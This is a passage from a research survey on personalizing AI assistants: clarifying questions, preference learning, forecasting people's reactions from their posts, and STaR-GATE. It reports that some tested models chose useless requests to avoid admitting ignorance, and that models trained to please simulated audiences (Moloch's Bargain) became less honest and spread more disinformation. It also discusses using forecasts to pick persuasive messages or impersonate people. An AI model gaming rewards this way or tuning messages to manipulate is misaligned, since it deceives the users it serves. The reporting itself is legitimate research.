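Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, addressed unnecessary questions. To build their benchmark, ClearVQA, they took clear questions with known answers and had GPT-4 make some of them vague. In one example, a question about the item a man is resting on in an airport becomes "What is the item used for?" Because the researchers have the original question, they know what the imaginary user meant and that the right answer is carrying luggage.

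Their model, Ask-LLaVA, proposes a reading of the vague question, and GPT-4 plays the user by answering yes or no. Ask-LLaVA has to answer the question after at most three attempts. Jian and colleagues first trained it on example conversations, including a balanced share of clear questions with direct answers. They then used DPO to train it to prefer a clarifying question over a direct answer when the user's question was vague, and the reverse when it was clear.

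The test set had equal numbers of vague and clear questions. The larger of two Ask-LLaVA models asked for clarification on 54% of the vague ones, and 94% of its clarifying questions were necessary. GPT-4o, instructed to ask if a question seemed ambiguous, did so for 44% of the vague ones, and 71% of its clarifying questions were necessary. In a test with 1,000 questions of each kind, those rates would mean about 35 needless clarifying questions from Ask-LLaVA and 185 from GPT-4o.

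Asking also improved the answers. Ask-LLaVA scored 37.9 on vague questions when it could ask first and 31.6 when it had to answer immediately. The original LLaVA scored 31.9, so the gain did not come from the training making the model better at understanding pictures. Comparing Ask-LLaVA's two scores is a fairer test than MACAROON's final comparison because the same model answers both times.

The gain was smaller on 400 ambiguous questions that people had written for another data set. The model asked in 41% of cases, and asking raised the score from 35.3 to 39.7. Yes-or-no questions are easy to answer, but the method is limited to cases where the model can guess what the user meant, so it wouldn't work well for learning a user's budget or taste in furniture. Jian and colleagues also found that when Ask-LLaVA's first guess was wrong, it rarely made a substantially different one.

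### ProactiveBench: asking the user for a better view

Newer vision models still seldom ask for what they need. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 of them on pictures that don't show enough to answer the question. The user could help with a simple action, such as moving a block that hides an object, turning a product round or adding lines to a sketch. The benchmark has 7,557 cases from seven existing data sets and excludes those that models often got right from the first picture.

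In the main version, the model chooses from a list of four possible answers, "I do not know", and one or more requests to the user. A request brings up the next picture, which may show more. A wrong answer or "I do not know" ends the attempt.

The models identified the subject 79.8% of the time on average when they saw a clear picture from the start. Their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower when they had to request a better view. The gap was largest for objects hidden behind blocks, where average accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, made almost no requests about those objects and identified none of them.

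GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was 24.8%, the same as LLaVA-1.5's, a much older and smaller model. That figure depended heavily on one set of cropped photographs, where GPT-5.2 scored 93.6% while almost never asking for anything. De Min and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models had seen those photographs during training, but they couldn't check.

Larger models were not reliably better at asking, and a model that asked often hadn't necessarily identified what information was missing. The researchers tested this by replacing the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the picture was a drawing. Some models then stopped choosing requests. Others kept choosing them, and one version of LLaVA-NeXT did so more often, going from 37% of its decisions to 49%. These models were apparently choosing requests to avoid "I do not know" rather than to get information.

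Hints, such as telling the models that moving the object in front might help, led to 1.9 more requests per case on average but raised accuracy by only 8.3 points, to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the models kept making requests until they ran out of turns. Showing them the earlier part of the conversation made them ask more and lowered their accuracy, because they tended to repeat what they had done before.

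Training worked better. The researchers gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a smaller reward r for a useful request and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, its average reward is p for answering and r for making a useful request, so it should answer when p is greater than r and ask when p is smaller. With r at 0.5, the model gains from asking only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. With r at 1, asking is never worse than answering, so the model has no reason to stop asking.

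A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, followed this pattern. Training with r at 0.5 raised its accuracy from 11.0% to 37.4%, with 0.9 requests per case. With r at 1, it made 15.1 requests per case and rarely reached a correct answer. LLaVA-NeXT did better with the same reward, reaching 40.7% with 3.7 requests. Both models trained only on sketches and cropped photographs but also improved on other kinds of picture. Their best results were still far below their results on clear pictures.

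The same calculation helps explain the risk in MACAROON's method. Its self-imagined pairs never use a direct answer to a clear question as the good response, so the model has to learn when to answer from the general samples alone.

### ALOE: picking up preferences during a conversation

A vision model can often ask for the specific fact it lacks, such as which man the user means. Preferences about tone, subject or level of detail are harder to ask about, but users may reveal them without being asked. In *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*, Wu, Fung and colleagues (2024) trained text models to use what users reveal in this way. Three of the researchers had also worked on MACAROON. ALOE, from "align with customized preferences", is strictly the name of their benchmark, but this section uses it for the whole project.

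In the paper's example, a cheerful user in Los Angeles has just finished a painting and wants ideas for an afternoon out with their daughter. The assistant answers in the same lively tone, suggests a virtual reality art exhibition and asks how old the daughter is. The user gets a useful suggestion without having to answer a question first, and the assistant later uses the daughter's age to mention a possible student discount. ALOE's training rewards responses that fit the user, whether or not they include a question.

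The researchers began by inventing users. They wrote 20 short profiles covering things like jobs and interests, then repeatedly showed GPT-4o five randomly chosen profiles and had it write 20 more. A program compared each new profile with the existing ones and discarded it if its similarity to any of them was above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. They stopped when few new profiles passed. They created a separate list of personalities the same way.

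This gave 330 profiles and 71 personalities, which the researchers combined at random into 3,310 personas. The personas are less varied than one might expect from that number, because on average each profile appears in about ten of them and each personality in about 47.

GPT-4o then produced the conversations by playing four roles. In every turn:

1. One copy plays the user, following the full persona, and writes a message.
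2. Another reads the conversation and the full persona, and lists the traits that the user has revealed so far.
3. A third writes a response that suits those traits. This is the preferred response.
4. A fourth responds to the message without any information about the persona. This is the rejected response.

The program picks one of the two responses at random, and the user's next message replies to it. Each conversation runs for up to ten turns and forms a tree in which every turn has two branches and only one continues. The dataset has more than 3,000 conversations.

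The random choice is useful because it exposes the model to conversations that have gone badly as well as ones that have gone well. The list of revealed traits is more questionable, because the copy of GPT-4o that writes it can see the whole persona and only has to match clues to it. The trained model will have to work out the traits from the conversation alone.

### Training on preferred and rejected responses

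Wu and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo. They first trained the models to reproduce the preferred responses, mixing in conversations from a data set for AI agents to maintain the models' general skills. They then used DPO, which was possible because every turn in this stage had both a preferred and a rejected response.

For a preferred response p and a rejected response r, DPO makes this quantity as large as possible:

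log σ( β · [ log P(p)/P₀(p) − log P(r)/P₀(r) ] )

P is the probability that the model now gives a response, and P₀ is that probability before this stage. σ is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with each response's score being the change in its probability. β controls how strongly these changes count, and the researchers set it to 0.9.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. The expression in square brackets is then ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.25, and applying σ gives about 0.78. The model's implied probability that the user would prefer the tailored response has therefore risen from 50% at the start of the stage to about 78%.

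### The ten-turn test

The researchers tested the model on 100 new personas, which people checked to make sure they differed from each other and from those used in training. GPT-4o played each persona in a ten-turn conversation with the model and rated each of the model's responses from 1 to 5 for how well it fitted the user's likely preferences. The alignment level for a turn is the average rating across the 100 personas. The improvement rate is the slope of a straight line fitted through the ten levels, and it measures how much the alignment level rises per turn.

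The four models' average alignment level rose by 32% after training. The details for Mistral and OLMo show where the improvement came from:

| Model and training | Turn 1 | Turn 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 3.40 | 3.68 | 3.51 |
| Mistral, rejected responses only | 3.59 | 3.78 | 3.51 |
| Mistral, preferred responses only | 3.64 | 4.08 | 3.85 |
| Mistral, full training | 3.85 | 4.60 | 4.21 |
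| OLMo, before training | 2.55 | 2.82 | 2.89 |
| OLMo, rejected responses only | 3.26 | 3.79 | 3.31 |
| OLMo, preferred responses only | 3.51 | 4.15 | 3.69 |
| OLMo, full training | 4.23 | 4.88 | 4.65 |

Mistral's figures support the idea that it learned about the user as the conversation went on. Its lead over the untrained version doubled, from 0.45 points in the first turn to 0.92 in the tenth. Its improvement rate rose from 0.011 to 0.095 points per turn.

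OLMo's improvement is larger but harder to attribute to learning about the user. Its lead was already 1.68 points in the first turn and was 2.06 in the tenth, so most of it didn't depend on a long conversation. After one message, a model can match the user's tone but has little other information about them. Part of the lead may come from a style that GPT-4o, the judge, rates highly whoever the user is. Training OLMo on the rejected responses, which GPT-4o wrote without access to the persona, also raised its average from 2.89 to 3.31. Imitating GPT-4o therefore seems to have improved OLMo's scores, although the same training didn't raise Mistral's average.

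The paper reports two different averages for untrained Qwen2, 4.67 in the text and 3.81 in the results table. Ten ratings between 1 and 5 cannot average 4.67 with the reported slope of 0.254, but they can average 3.81. Untrained Qwen2 therefore adapted quickly without ALOE. The trained version had a lower slope because it reached 4.98 in the later turns and had almost no room left to improve.

Three people each scored 50 responses to check GPT-4o's ratings. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.789 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, although the sample was small. The check shows only that people and GPT-4o agree about what an invented user would like, and no real user rated a response to their own message. GPT-4o also had the full persona while rating, so a response might gain or lose marks over traits the user had not yet revealed.

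### How later work used and criticised ALOE

Other researchers have reused ALOE's data and measures, and some have added what it leaves out. ALOE doesn't test whether a model asks when it needs to, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) created ALOE-Unseen in *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues*. They took a persona trait that hadn't come up in the conversation, such as a food allergy, and wrote a request that depended on it, such as one for a restaurant recommendation. To succeed, a model has to detect that the information is missing and ask for it.

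Their own system, PersonalAgent, keeps a written profile of the user and updates it after every turn. For each request, it works out which preferences would matter and looks for them in the profile. If it finds nothing relevant, it asks the user. Without further training, the underlying model scored 70.8% on the ordinary ALOE conversations but only 34.7% on ALOE-Unseen. DPO, the second stage of ALOE's own training, raised the ALOE-Unseen score to 49.6%, and PersonalAgent reached 68.4%. Evidently a model can become good at using the preferences it has been told but still be poor at noticing when one is missing. Every case in ALOE-Unseen calls for a question, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a model asks unnecessarily.

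*LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that ALOE's persona keywords, such as "extroverted", are too coarse to make simulated users differ in realistic ways. It also criticises ALOE's use of a single conversation and a single score, which can't reveal whether a model failed on tone, length, humour or something else. LikeBench describes each persona using 35 aspects of personality and a separate conversation style. Its simulated users talk to a model over ten sessions and rate it on seven qualities, but it keeps ALOE's method of fitting a line to measure improvement.

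Models that remembered more about a user didn't always give better responses. Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per user with 93% accuracy, while DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy, but DeepSeek R1 scored 28% higher on how much the simulated users liked its responses. Most models improved little, if at all, from one session to the next.

In September 2026, *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used ALOE as its main benchmark, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The paper's system, CORE, addresses a risk that comes with any saved profile. If a vegetarian asks for a bolognese recipe because a relative is visiting, a model that records every hint might start recommending meat.

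For each new piece of evidence, CORE decides whether to change the profile, leave the matter open or ignore the evidence. It then decides separately whether to respond or ask a clarifying question. CORE had the highest alignment scores on ALOE among the methods compared. But ALOE's invented users keep the same persona for all ten turns, so the CORE paper adds another benchmark, PERSIST, to test whether vague hints and social pressure change a model's picture of the user, and a further test for real changes of mind.

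## Response forecasting: predicting how a given person will react

MACAROON and ALOE get their information from a conversation with the user. A model can also predict a person's reaction to something new from what they have already written elsewhere, such as years of social media posts, without asking them anything. In the GATE framework, this reduces C(s), the user's effort, to zero. Its usefulness depends on how good the predictions are.

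Heng Ji's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three papers on response forecasting in 2023 and 2024. They worked with news rather than personal requests. Given a headline and a person who replied to it, the model forecasts the reply.

### The task and the data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas*, called the task response forecasting on personas for news media. The persona here describes a real person. It consists of the short profile they wrote on Twitter and their earlier posts. From the persona and a headline, the model predicts three things:

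- the polarity of the reply, which is positive, negative or neutral
- its intensity, from 0 to 3
- its wording.

In an invented example, a nurse called Dana has the profile "ER nurse. Two dogs, no sleep." Her recent posts complain about understaffed night shifts. Given the headline "City votes to close two hospitals," the model predicts a negative reply with an intensity of 3, worded "Where are these patients supposed to go?" Dana actually replies "We're already full every single night", which readers label as negative with an intensity of 2. The model got the polarity right and missed the intensity by one. The two replies make a similar point but share hardly any words. Scores based on matching words were low for every model in the paper, so the researchers put more weight on polarity and intensity.

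The data set contains 13,357 replies to 3,847 headlines that CNN Breaking News posted on Twitter between January 2017 and January 2019. Each person's history includes only posts from before their first reply in the data set, so the model couldn't use later posts to make its predictions. The final test used 1,039 replies.

A program labelled the replies in the training data, and three paid crowd workers labelled each of the other replies, agreeing 81.3% of the time. The writers did not label their own replies, so a correct forecast matches how crowd workers read a reply, which may differ from what the writer felt. A sarcastic "Great job, everyone" could easily get the wrong label. The data also leave out everyone who saw a headline and didn't reply, so they can't be used to test whether a model would recognise that somebody doesn't care.

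### What the persona adds

Sun and colleagues trained three language models on the task. The best was BART, a model from 2019, and they retrained it with parts of the persona missing:

| Information given to BART | Polarity accuracy | Intensity correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, profile and past posts | 67.9% | 0.62 |
| Headline and past posts | 67.3% | 0.58 |
| Headline and profile | 59.0% | 0.49 |
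| Headline only | 61.4% | 0.45 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that predicted and actual intensity rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. Always guessing the most common polarity would be right 43.4% of the time.

BART did much better than that from the headline alone, presumably because some news gets a similar reaction from nearly everyone. The full persona added 6.4 percentage points of accuracy and improved the intensity forecasts more clearly. Most of the benefit came from past posts. Profiles averaged only about eleven tokens (words or parts of words). Adding a profile without posts lowered accuracy but raised a second score that weights the three polarities equally, so the headline-only model probably did well on the common polarity and badly on the rarer ones.

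### SocialSense: using a person's connections

If past posts matter this much, people who rarely post are a problem, and most people rarely post. The most active quarter of Twitter users write 97% of the tweets. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Silent Majority*, tried to fill the gap with information from other people. Their system, SocialSense, works in three steps:

1. ChatGPT reads a person's profile and posts and infers the values behind them. It chooses from two lists taken from psychology. One has ten human values, such as tradition, security and achievement. The other has moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty.
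2. A program builds a graph, which is a network of points and links. The points are people, headlines and values. A link joins two people if one follows the other, a person and a headline if the person replied to it, and a person and a value if ChatGPT thinks they hold it. The network has 18,634 people and about 1.7 million links.
3. A neural network spreads information along the links. Each person starts as a list of numbers that summarises their profile and posts. The network updates this list using the lists of the people, headlines and values connected to it, then combines the result with the headline to predict polarity or intensity.

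The value points link people who share values but aren't directly connected. Over 44.6% of the people in the network shared values with someone at least two steps away, whose reactions would otherwise have been hard to use. Suppose Dana has posted only three times, but she follows two doctors and a nurses' union, and ChatGPT links her to "care". SocialSense can then use how people with similar links reacted to hospital closures. Her three posts give little evidence of her values, but SocialSense can also use the accounts she follows, which don't depend on how much she writes.

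SocialSense predicted polarity correctly 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for RoBERTa, which used only text. The comparison leaves out BART, which had reached 67.9% on the same test in the group's earlier paper. SocialSense improved on that previous best by 2.6 points, but its intensity correlation of 0.62 was no better than BART's.

The advantage was much larger for lurkers, whom Sun and colleagues defined as people with fewer than 50 past posts. SocialSense's predictions were right for 71.0% of their replies and RoBERTa's for 60.8%. For people who did not appear in the training data, the figures were 62.6% and 55.2%. The graph also made SocialSense less dependent on old posts. Without those posts, its polarity accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, while BART's fell by almost nine.

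The same results suggest that the graph may not help with active users. Lurkers wrote 745 of the test replies. If these are part of the main test set of 1,039, as they seem to be, SocialSense was right on about 69% of the other 294 and RoBERTa on about 77%. When someone has written a lot, information from their neighbours may obscure the evidence in their own posts.

### Persona-DB: condensing a record and borrowing from others

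A long record causes a different problem. Hundreds of posts take up space in a prompt, and only a few of them have anything to do with a given headline. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Persona-DB*, had GPT-3.5 reorganise each person's record into four layers:

- History contains the original posts.
- The distilled persona lists facts and opinions found in those posts, such as criticism of a decision to spend less on community services.
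- The induced persona contains broader conclusions, such as a general concern about social justice.
- The cache describes the person under a fixed set of broad headings, which are the same for everyone and make people easy to compare.

A broad conclusion saves space because one line can apply to many headlines, but it can also be wrong. Three people rated the accuracy of 50 of GPT-3.5's extractions, giving them an average of 3.9 out of 5.

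The program then looks for people with similar caches and adds their records to a shared pool, a step named JOIN after the database command that combines tables. When a headline comes in, the program retrieves the items that seem most relevant, taking a set share from other people's records. In the main test, it retrieved 40 items, 10 (25%) from similar people's records and 30 from the person's own. GPT-3.5 made the forecast from these items without any training on the task.

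These are its polarity results on the news data, along with those of simpler ways of giving GPT-3.5 the same record:

| Information given to GPT-3.5 | All users | 100 users with the shortest records |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 59.6% | 68.0% |
| Summaries written for the task | 60.0% | 69.9% |
| Persona-DB without borrowing | 61.8% | 73.8% |
| Persona-DB | 62.7% | 77.7% |

Persona-DB beat the full history while using less text, though the overall gain was only about three points. Retrieving the 40 most relevant original posts gave 58.5%. With 10 items, Persona-DB scored 60.4% and the task summaries 60.2%. For the 300 people with the longest records, Persona-DB scored 65.6% and the full history 61.7%.

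The improvement for people with short records is weak evidence that other people's data help, because it comes from a small test. The percentages fit a total of 103 replies, of which Persona-DB would have got 80 right with borrowing and 76 without it. Intensity forecasts for this group also improved, from a correlation of 0.53 without borrowing to 0.57 with it. Sun and colleagues also found that the best share of borrowed items depends on how much the program retrieves. When it retrieved few items, borrowing sometimes made the forecasts worse because it displaced the person's own most relevant posts.

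BART and SocialSense were more accurate on the same headlines, but needed thousands of labelled replies for training. Persona-DB works with any capable language model, and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

The researchers also tested Persona-DB on OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice answers from Pew Research Center surveys in the United States. The persona consists of a respondent's demographic details and earlier answers, and the model predicts which option they chose on another question. The test covered biomedical and food issues, global attitudes, and expectations for America in 2050, with 1,000 answers for each. Persona-DB was more accurate than the baselines on all three topics and did particularly well on global attitudes. This task is closer to predicting a stated preference than the Twitter task, because respondents picked the answers themselves and nobody had to interpret them. However,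 the record exists only because Pew had already asked these people many questions.

### SocialAlign: individuals and crowds

In *From Individuals to Crowds*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) collected 7,837 posts about 53 topics from the Chinese social network Weibo, along with 476,605 older posts by the same 6,401 people. In their system, SocialAlign, GPT-4 first describes each person's interests, language style, emotional tone, personality and values. A smaller model trained on Weibo posts then writes a comment that person might make. Another model assigns the comment to one of seven emotions, and the system adds up these labels to forecast the crowd's overall mood.

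On three topics from November 2024, SocialAlign predicted the right emotion for 35.6% to 48.2% of people, compared with 27.8% to 44.4% for the best alternative on each topic. Its average accuracy fell from 43.9% to 33.3% when the record lacked the written personas, and to 30.0% when it lacked the old posts.

A model can correctly forecast how a crowd will react overall while being wrong about the individuals in it. For example, if 50 people are angry and 50 are calm, a model that swaps the two groups predicts the crowd perfectly but gets every person wrong. In a milder case, on a topic about financial scams, standard training on Weibo posts raised a model's accuracy for individuals from 37.7% to 44.4% but made its crowd forecast very slightly worse. A company that wants to know how people will react to an announcement may need only the crowd forecast, while an assistant serving one user needs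 the individual one.

### iNews: asking readers how they felt

The Twitter and Weibo studies infer feelings from what people wrote, whereas Hu and Collier (2025), in *iNews*, asked readers directly. In their study, 291 people in the United Kingdom each rated about 50 Facebook posts by British news outlets. The ratings included arousal, or how strongly a post stirred them up, on a scale from 1 to 7. Readers also completed a survey about their age, politics, personality, news habits and trust in the media.

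Hu and Collier then measured how much of the variation in arousal ratings they could explain. The post a reader had seen explained 13.1%. Adding 47 persona variables from the survey raised this to 28.6%. Replacing those variables with the reader's identity, which captures any stable difference between readers, gave 31.7%. The survey variables therefore provided about five sixths of the improvement that identity did, although some of that fit could be due to chance because there were 47 variables and only 291 people.

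The figures mainly concern how strongly people react in general. If Ann's ratings are usually two points higher than Ben's, the persona variables may help explain why. The analysis doesn't test whether Ann's traits make her react more to crime and Ben's make him react more to football. An assistant choosing articles for them would need to know this. Even when the analysis included the reader's identity, more than two thirds of the variation remained unexplained.

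Individual ratings were also hard for language models to predict. In a test with 30 of the readers, Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the exact rating from text descriptions of the posts 29.4% of the time. The reader's survey answers raised this to 36.4%, and 32 of their earlier ratings raised it to 44.4%. With GPT-4o, the survey answers lowered accuracy on the same descriptions from 31.4% to 27.5%. For most models, more than 70% of forecasts were within one point of the real rating, but Hu and Collier note that always guessing the average would probably do about as well. Newer models may do better, and they can also be tested on *Persona-E²* (2026), which includes readers' own emotional reactions to 3,111 events and measurements of their personalities.

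### How much of a forecast is personal

A forecast can improve a lot without the model learning much about the person. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, had small language models predict people's replies to tweets, and measured how far each prediction was from the real reply in meaning. These are the distances for Llama 3.1 in English, where lower is better:

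| Information about the person | Before training | After training on other people's replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| A written biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Up to 29 past replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |

Before training, a person's past replies helped the model predict their response much more than a biography did. But past replies also showed the model what a reply looks like, including how short it should be. After the model learned this from other people's replies, it did slightly better with no information about the person than it had before training with their past replies. Information about the person still helped after training, but only a little.

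Much richer records have the same problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions, covering 164 outcomes in 19 studies. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, models given no personal information averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629.

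The additional answers were more useful for telling people apart. The correlation between twins and their humans was 0.20 with these answers and 0.145 with demographics alone, though both figures are low. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that a few profile variables predict the twins' answers better than they predict the real people's. It also notes that models built from two-hour interviews beat models with only demographics, so the type of information may matter as well as the amount.

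Some researchers have changed what they train the forecaster to do. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to work out a person's stance, emotions, values and similar states before writing the reply, so that it doesn't just copy their style. On comments about news videos, it scored 9.6 out of 100 for matching the real comment, and the best alternative scored 7.9. In a live test, 111 participants replied to a Reddit post and then read the simulated replies. About 56% found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards replies that a model judge can't distinguish from the person's own. This should produce more natural replies, but a reply the person could plausibly have written may still differ from the one they would write.

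### What prediction can replace

Prediction is most useful when a mistake is easy to correct and asking would be tiresome. An assistant can reasonably infer from someone's messages that they like short answers, because they can easily ask for a longer one. Prediction is less suitable for decisions that are hard to undo, since even SocialSense, with only three polarities to choose from, was wrong about nearly three replies in ten.

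A more basic limitation is that a reaction doesn't specify what someone wants. Even a perfect forecast of Dana's reply would show only that the hospital closures make her angry. She might want the city to keep both hospitals open, accept the closures if the remaining hospital got more staff, or dislike the headline more than the decision. An assistant helping her write to the council would need to know which, and could find out by asking her one question.

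People's reactions can also conflict with what they want. They may feel miserable reading about a war and still want to follow it closely, so an assistant that hid every story likely to upset them would serve them badly. A forecast can still help by giving the assistant a guess to check with the user. "Do you want both hospitals kept open?" is easier to answer than "What do you think about health policy?" and lets Dana correct the guess.

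Records also have gaps that are easy to misread. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoPersona*, stress that a preference may be missing from a record only because nothing brought it out. Someone who writes only formal product reviews may enjoy jokes elsewhere, so a system that assumed they always prefer a formal style would be wrong about them.

### When borrowed data hide the individual

Borrowing from similar people fills such gaps by guessing that the person is typical. In one of Persona-DB's successes, the headline reported that Justin Gatlin had beaten Usain Bolt in the 100 metres. The user's retrieved posts, about things like the environment and technology, gave little indication of how they would react, and the baseline predicted a neutral reply. Persona-DB added other people's messages of support for Nigerian footballers and correctly predicted a positive one. Because this forecast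 rested on other people's enthusiasm for another sport, it would have been the same for a user who couldn't stand athletics.

CoPersona tries to make borrowing more selective by comparing people separately on several aspects, such as tone, values and favourite subjects, and giving less weight to aspects with little evidence. Two people who write alike but value different things can then be treated as similar in tone but not in values. Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods. The approach still assumes that people who agree on some aspects tend to agree on others, which fails for users with unusual combinations of tastes.

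Training one model on many users carries a similar risk. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes how common preferences can crowd out those of individuals and minorities. This is the same problem as with the cream and tomato sauces, which personalization was meant to solve. The harm may barely lower average accuracy, because few of the test users have unusual preferences.

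### Using forecasts to tune messages

The first paper in this line already proposed using forecasts to change the message. Sun and colleagues hoped publishers could spot a post likely to cause conflict before releasing it. They also suggested automatically rewriting an email to get a positive response from its recipient. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, helped fund all three Illinois papers.

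Someone writing an email can use the same forecast of what will annoy a colleague either to be considerate or to manipulate them. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, a 2026 paper on persuasion, comes closer to manipulation.

In the paper, a language model adopts a user's profile, reads a post by that user and a comment on it, and predicts whether the comment would change the user's mind. Someone could use the same method to test a hundred comments and send the one most likely to change the user's mind.

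The people in these records have usually not agreed to this use. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their data did not explicitly consent to being imitated by a model. They also warn that five to ten public replies may be enough to impersonate someone convincingly or to aim a message at a particular type of reader.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from a simulated audience. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and GPT-4o-mini judged them while playing 20 personas. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions the personas preferred. The messages generally became more popular with the personas and, in most cases, less honest. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell for the other.

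Part of the effect carried over to real people. Participants compared product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. In the simulated sales test, the same training had raised that model's rate of misrepresentation from 2.3% to 2.6%. None of the 20 personas was modeled on a participant, so forecasts can make messages more persuasive without being accurate about any particular person.

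## STaR-GATE and its successors: rewarding questions by the answers they lead to

Simulated people can also help train a model to ask better questions. A question is hard to score when the model asks it, because its value depends on the user's reply and how the model uses that reply. STaR-GATE and its successors therefore simulate the rest of the conversation. One language model asks a question, another answers as the user, and the first then writes its final response. Training rewards the question according to the quality of that response.

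MACAROON relied on written rules about which kinds of request call for a question. Simulating the conversation needs no such rules, because training rewards a question only if the reply is useful.

### How STaR-GATE works

STaR-GATE combines GATE's interviews with STaR, a method in which a model improves by training on its own successful attempts. Andukuri and colleagues gave three models different roles:

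- The Questioner, Mistral 7B, asks the questions and writes the final response. Training changes only this model.
- The Roleplayer, Mixtral 8x7B, answers as the user, following a persona that the Questioner can't see.
- The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the persona and the request and writes one ideal response, without seeing any conversation.

The researchers took everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, from a public collection and had GPT-4 invent 110 personas. Two training sets each pair 250 requests with 50 personas, and the test set pairs 50 new requests with 10 new personas. The Oracle wrote a separate response for each of the 25,500 pairs.

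A round of training has four steps:

1. For each pair in one training set, the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer, asking up to three questions in each.
2. A program calculates how probable the Oracle's response becomes after each conversation and keeps the conversation that makes it most probable.
3. The Questioner writes a final response based on that conversation.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original Questioner on the chosen questions and the final responses. They mask the user's answers, which means that the model can read them but training doesn't teach it to write them. The model therefore learns to ask and respond, not to imitate the user.

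The next round uses the improved Questioner and the other training set. The aim is to make this sum as large as possible:

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ 𝔼[ log P₀(gᵢⱼ | tᵢ, sᵢⱼ) ]

Here tᵢ is a request, sᵢⱼ is a conversation about it with persona j, and gᵢⱼ is the Oracle's response for that request and persona. P₀ is the probability the original Questioner assigns to this response, so the measure stays the same while the Questioner changes. 𝔼 is an average over the conversations the Questioner might have.

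Suppose a vegetarian who hates mushrooms asks for a pasta recipe, and the Oracle has written one for pasta with aubergine. After a conversation in which the Questioner asks "Is there anything you don't eat?", the Oracle's recipe has a log probability of −290. After one in which the Questioner asks "Do you own a large saucepan?", the recipe's log probability is −310. Both values are very low because the recipe has hundreds of words and a model would rarely write exactly those. The program only compares them, and it keeps the first conversation because its value is higher.

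This score is only as good as the Oracle's personalized responses. One of the paper's personas is Zara, an astrophysicist who sails and receives mysterious letters from a stranger. The Oracle's response about her job interview includes sensible advice to check her internet connection, because she lives at a remote research station. But it also compares unexpected interview questions to the letters and mentions that sailing calms her. A question that uncovered the letters would make this response more probable, even though the comparison is of little use to a job applicant.

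### How much of the gain came from better questions

After two rounds of training, GPT-4, which was given the persona, chose the trained model's final response over the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons. The Oracle's responses also became more probable with each round.

Some of that rise did not depend on the particular user. As a control, the researchers had the Roleplayer answer the questions as a randomly chosen different persona, then measured the probability of the Oracle's response for the original persona. The probability still rose from round to round, but stayed much lower than with the right persona. Andukuri and colleagues point out that the personas overlap. For example, one runs a bistro and another is learning to cook, so an answer about food from either could help with both. The gap between the two conditions is better evidence than the rise alone that the model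 had learned something specific to each user.

Two variants of the training show why the model should also train on its own final responses. When the researchers trained the model on questions alone, its win rate fell with each round, because it forgot how to respond and kept asking questions. When they trained it on the Oracle's responses instead of its own, the Oracle's responses became slightly more probable than under the full method, but the win rate first fell and then settled at about 50%. The Oracle had seen the whole persona, so its responses contained facts that the user never mentioned, and a model that copies them learns to invent facts about its users.

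In a further test, the trained model asked the questions but the original model wrote the final response. The win rate was only 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Andukuri and colleagues suggest that the original model had never learned to use such a conversation. That is plausible, but it also means that much of the 72% came from using the answers better rather than from asking better questions.

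### Double-turn preferences

STaR-GATE needs an ideal response for every user. For factual questions, a simpler standard is whether the user gets the right answer. Zhang and colleagues, whose study used the "football" example, called their method double-turn preferences because the judgement comes after the model's second turn. They designed it for human annotators but simulated the annotators in their experiments, with one simulated user for each accepted answer to a question.

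Suppose two people ask "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" One means cricket, which England won, and the other means rugby, which South Africa won. The model has three possible replies:

| First reply | Cricket fan ends up with | Rugby fan ends up with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "England." | England | England | 1/2 |
| "Was that the men's or the women's?" | England | England | 1/2 |
| "Which sport do you mean?" | England | South Africa | 2/2 |

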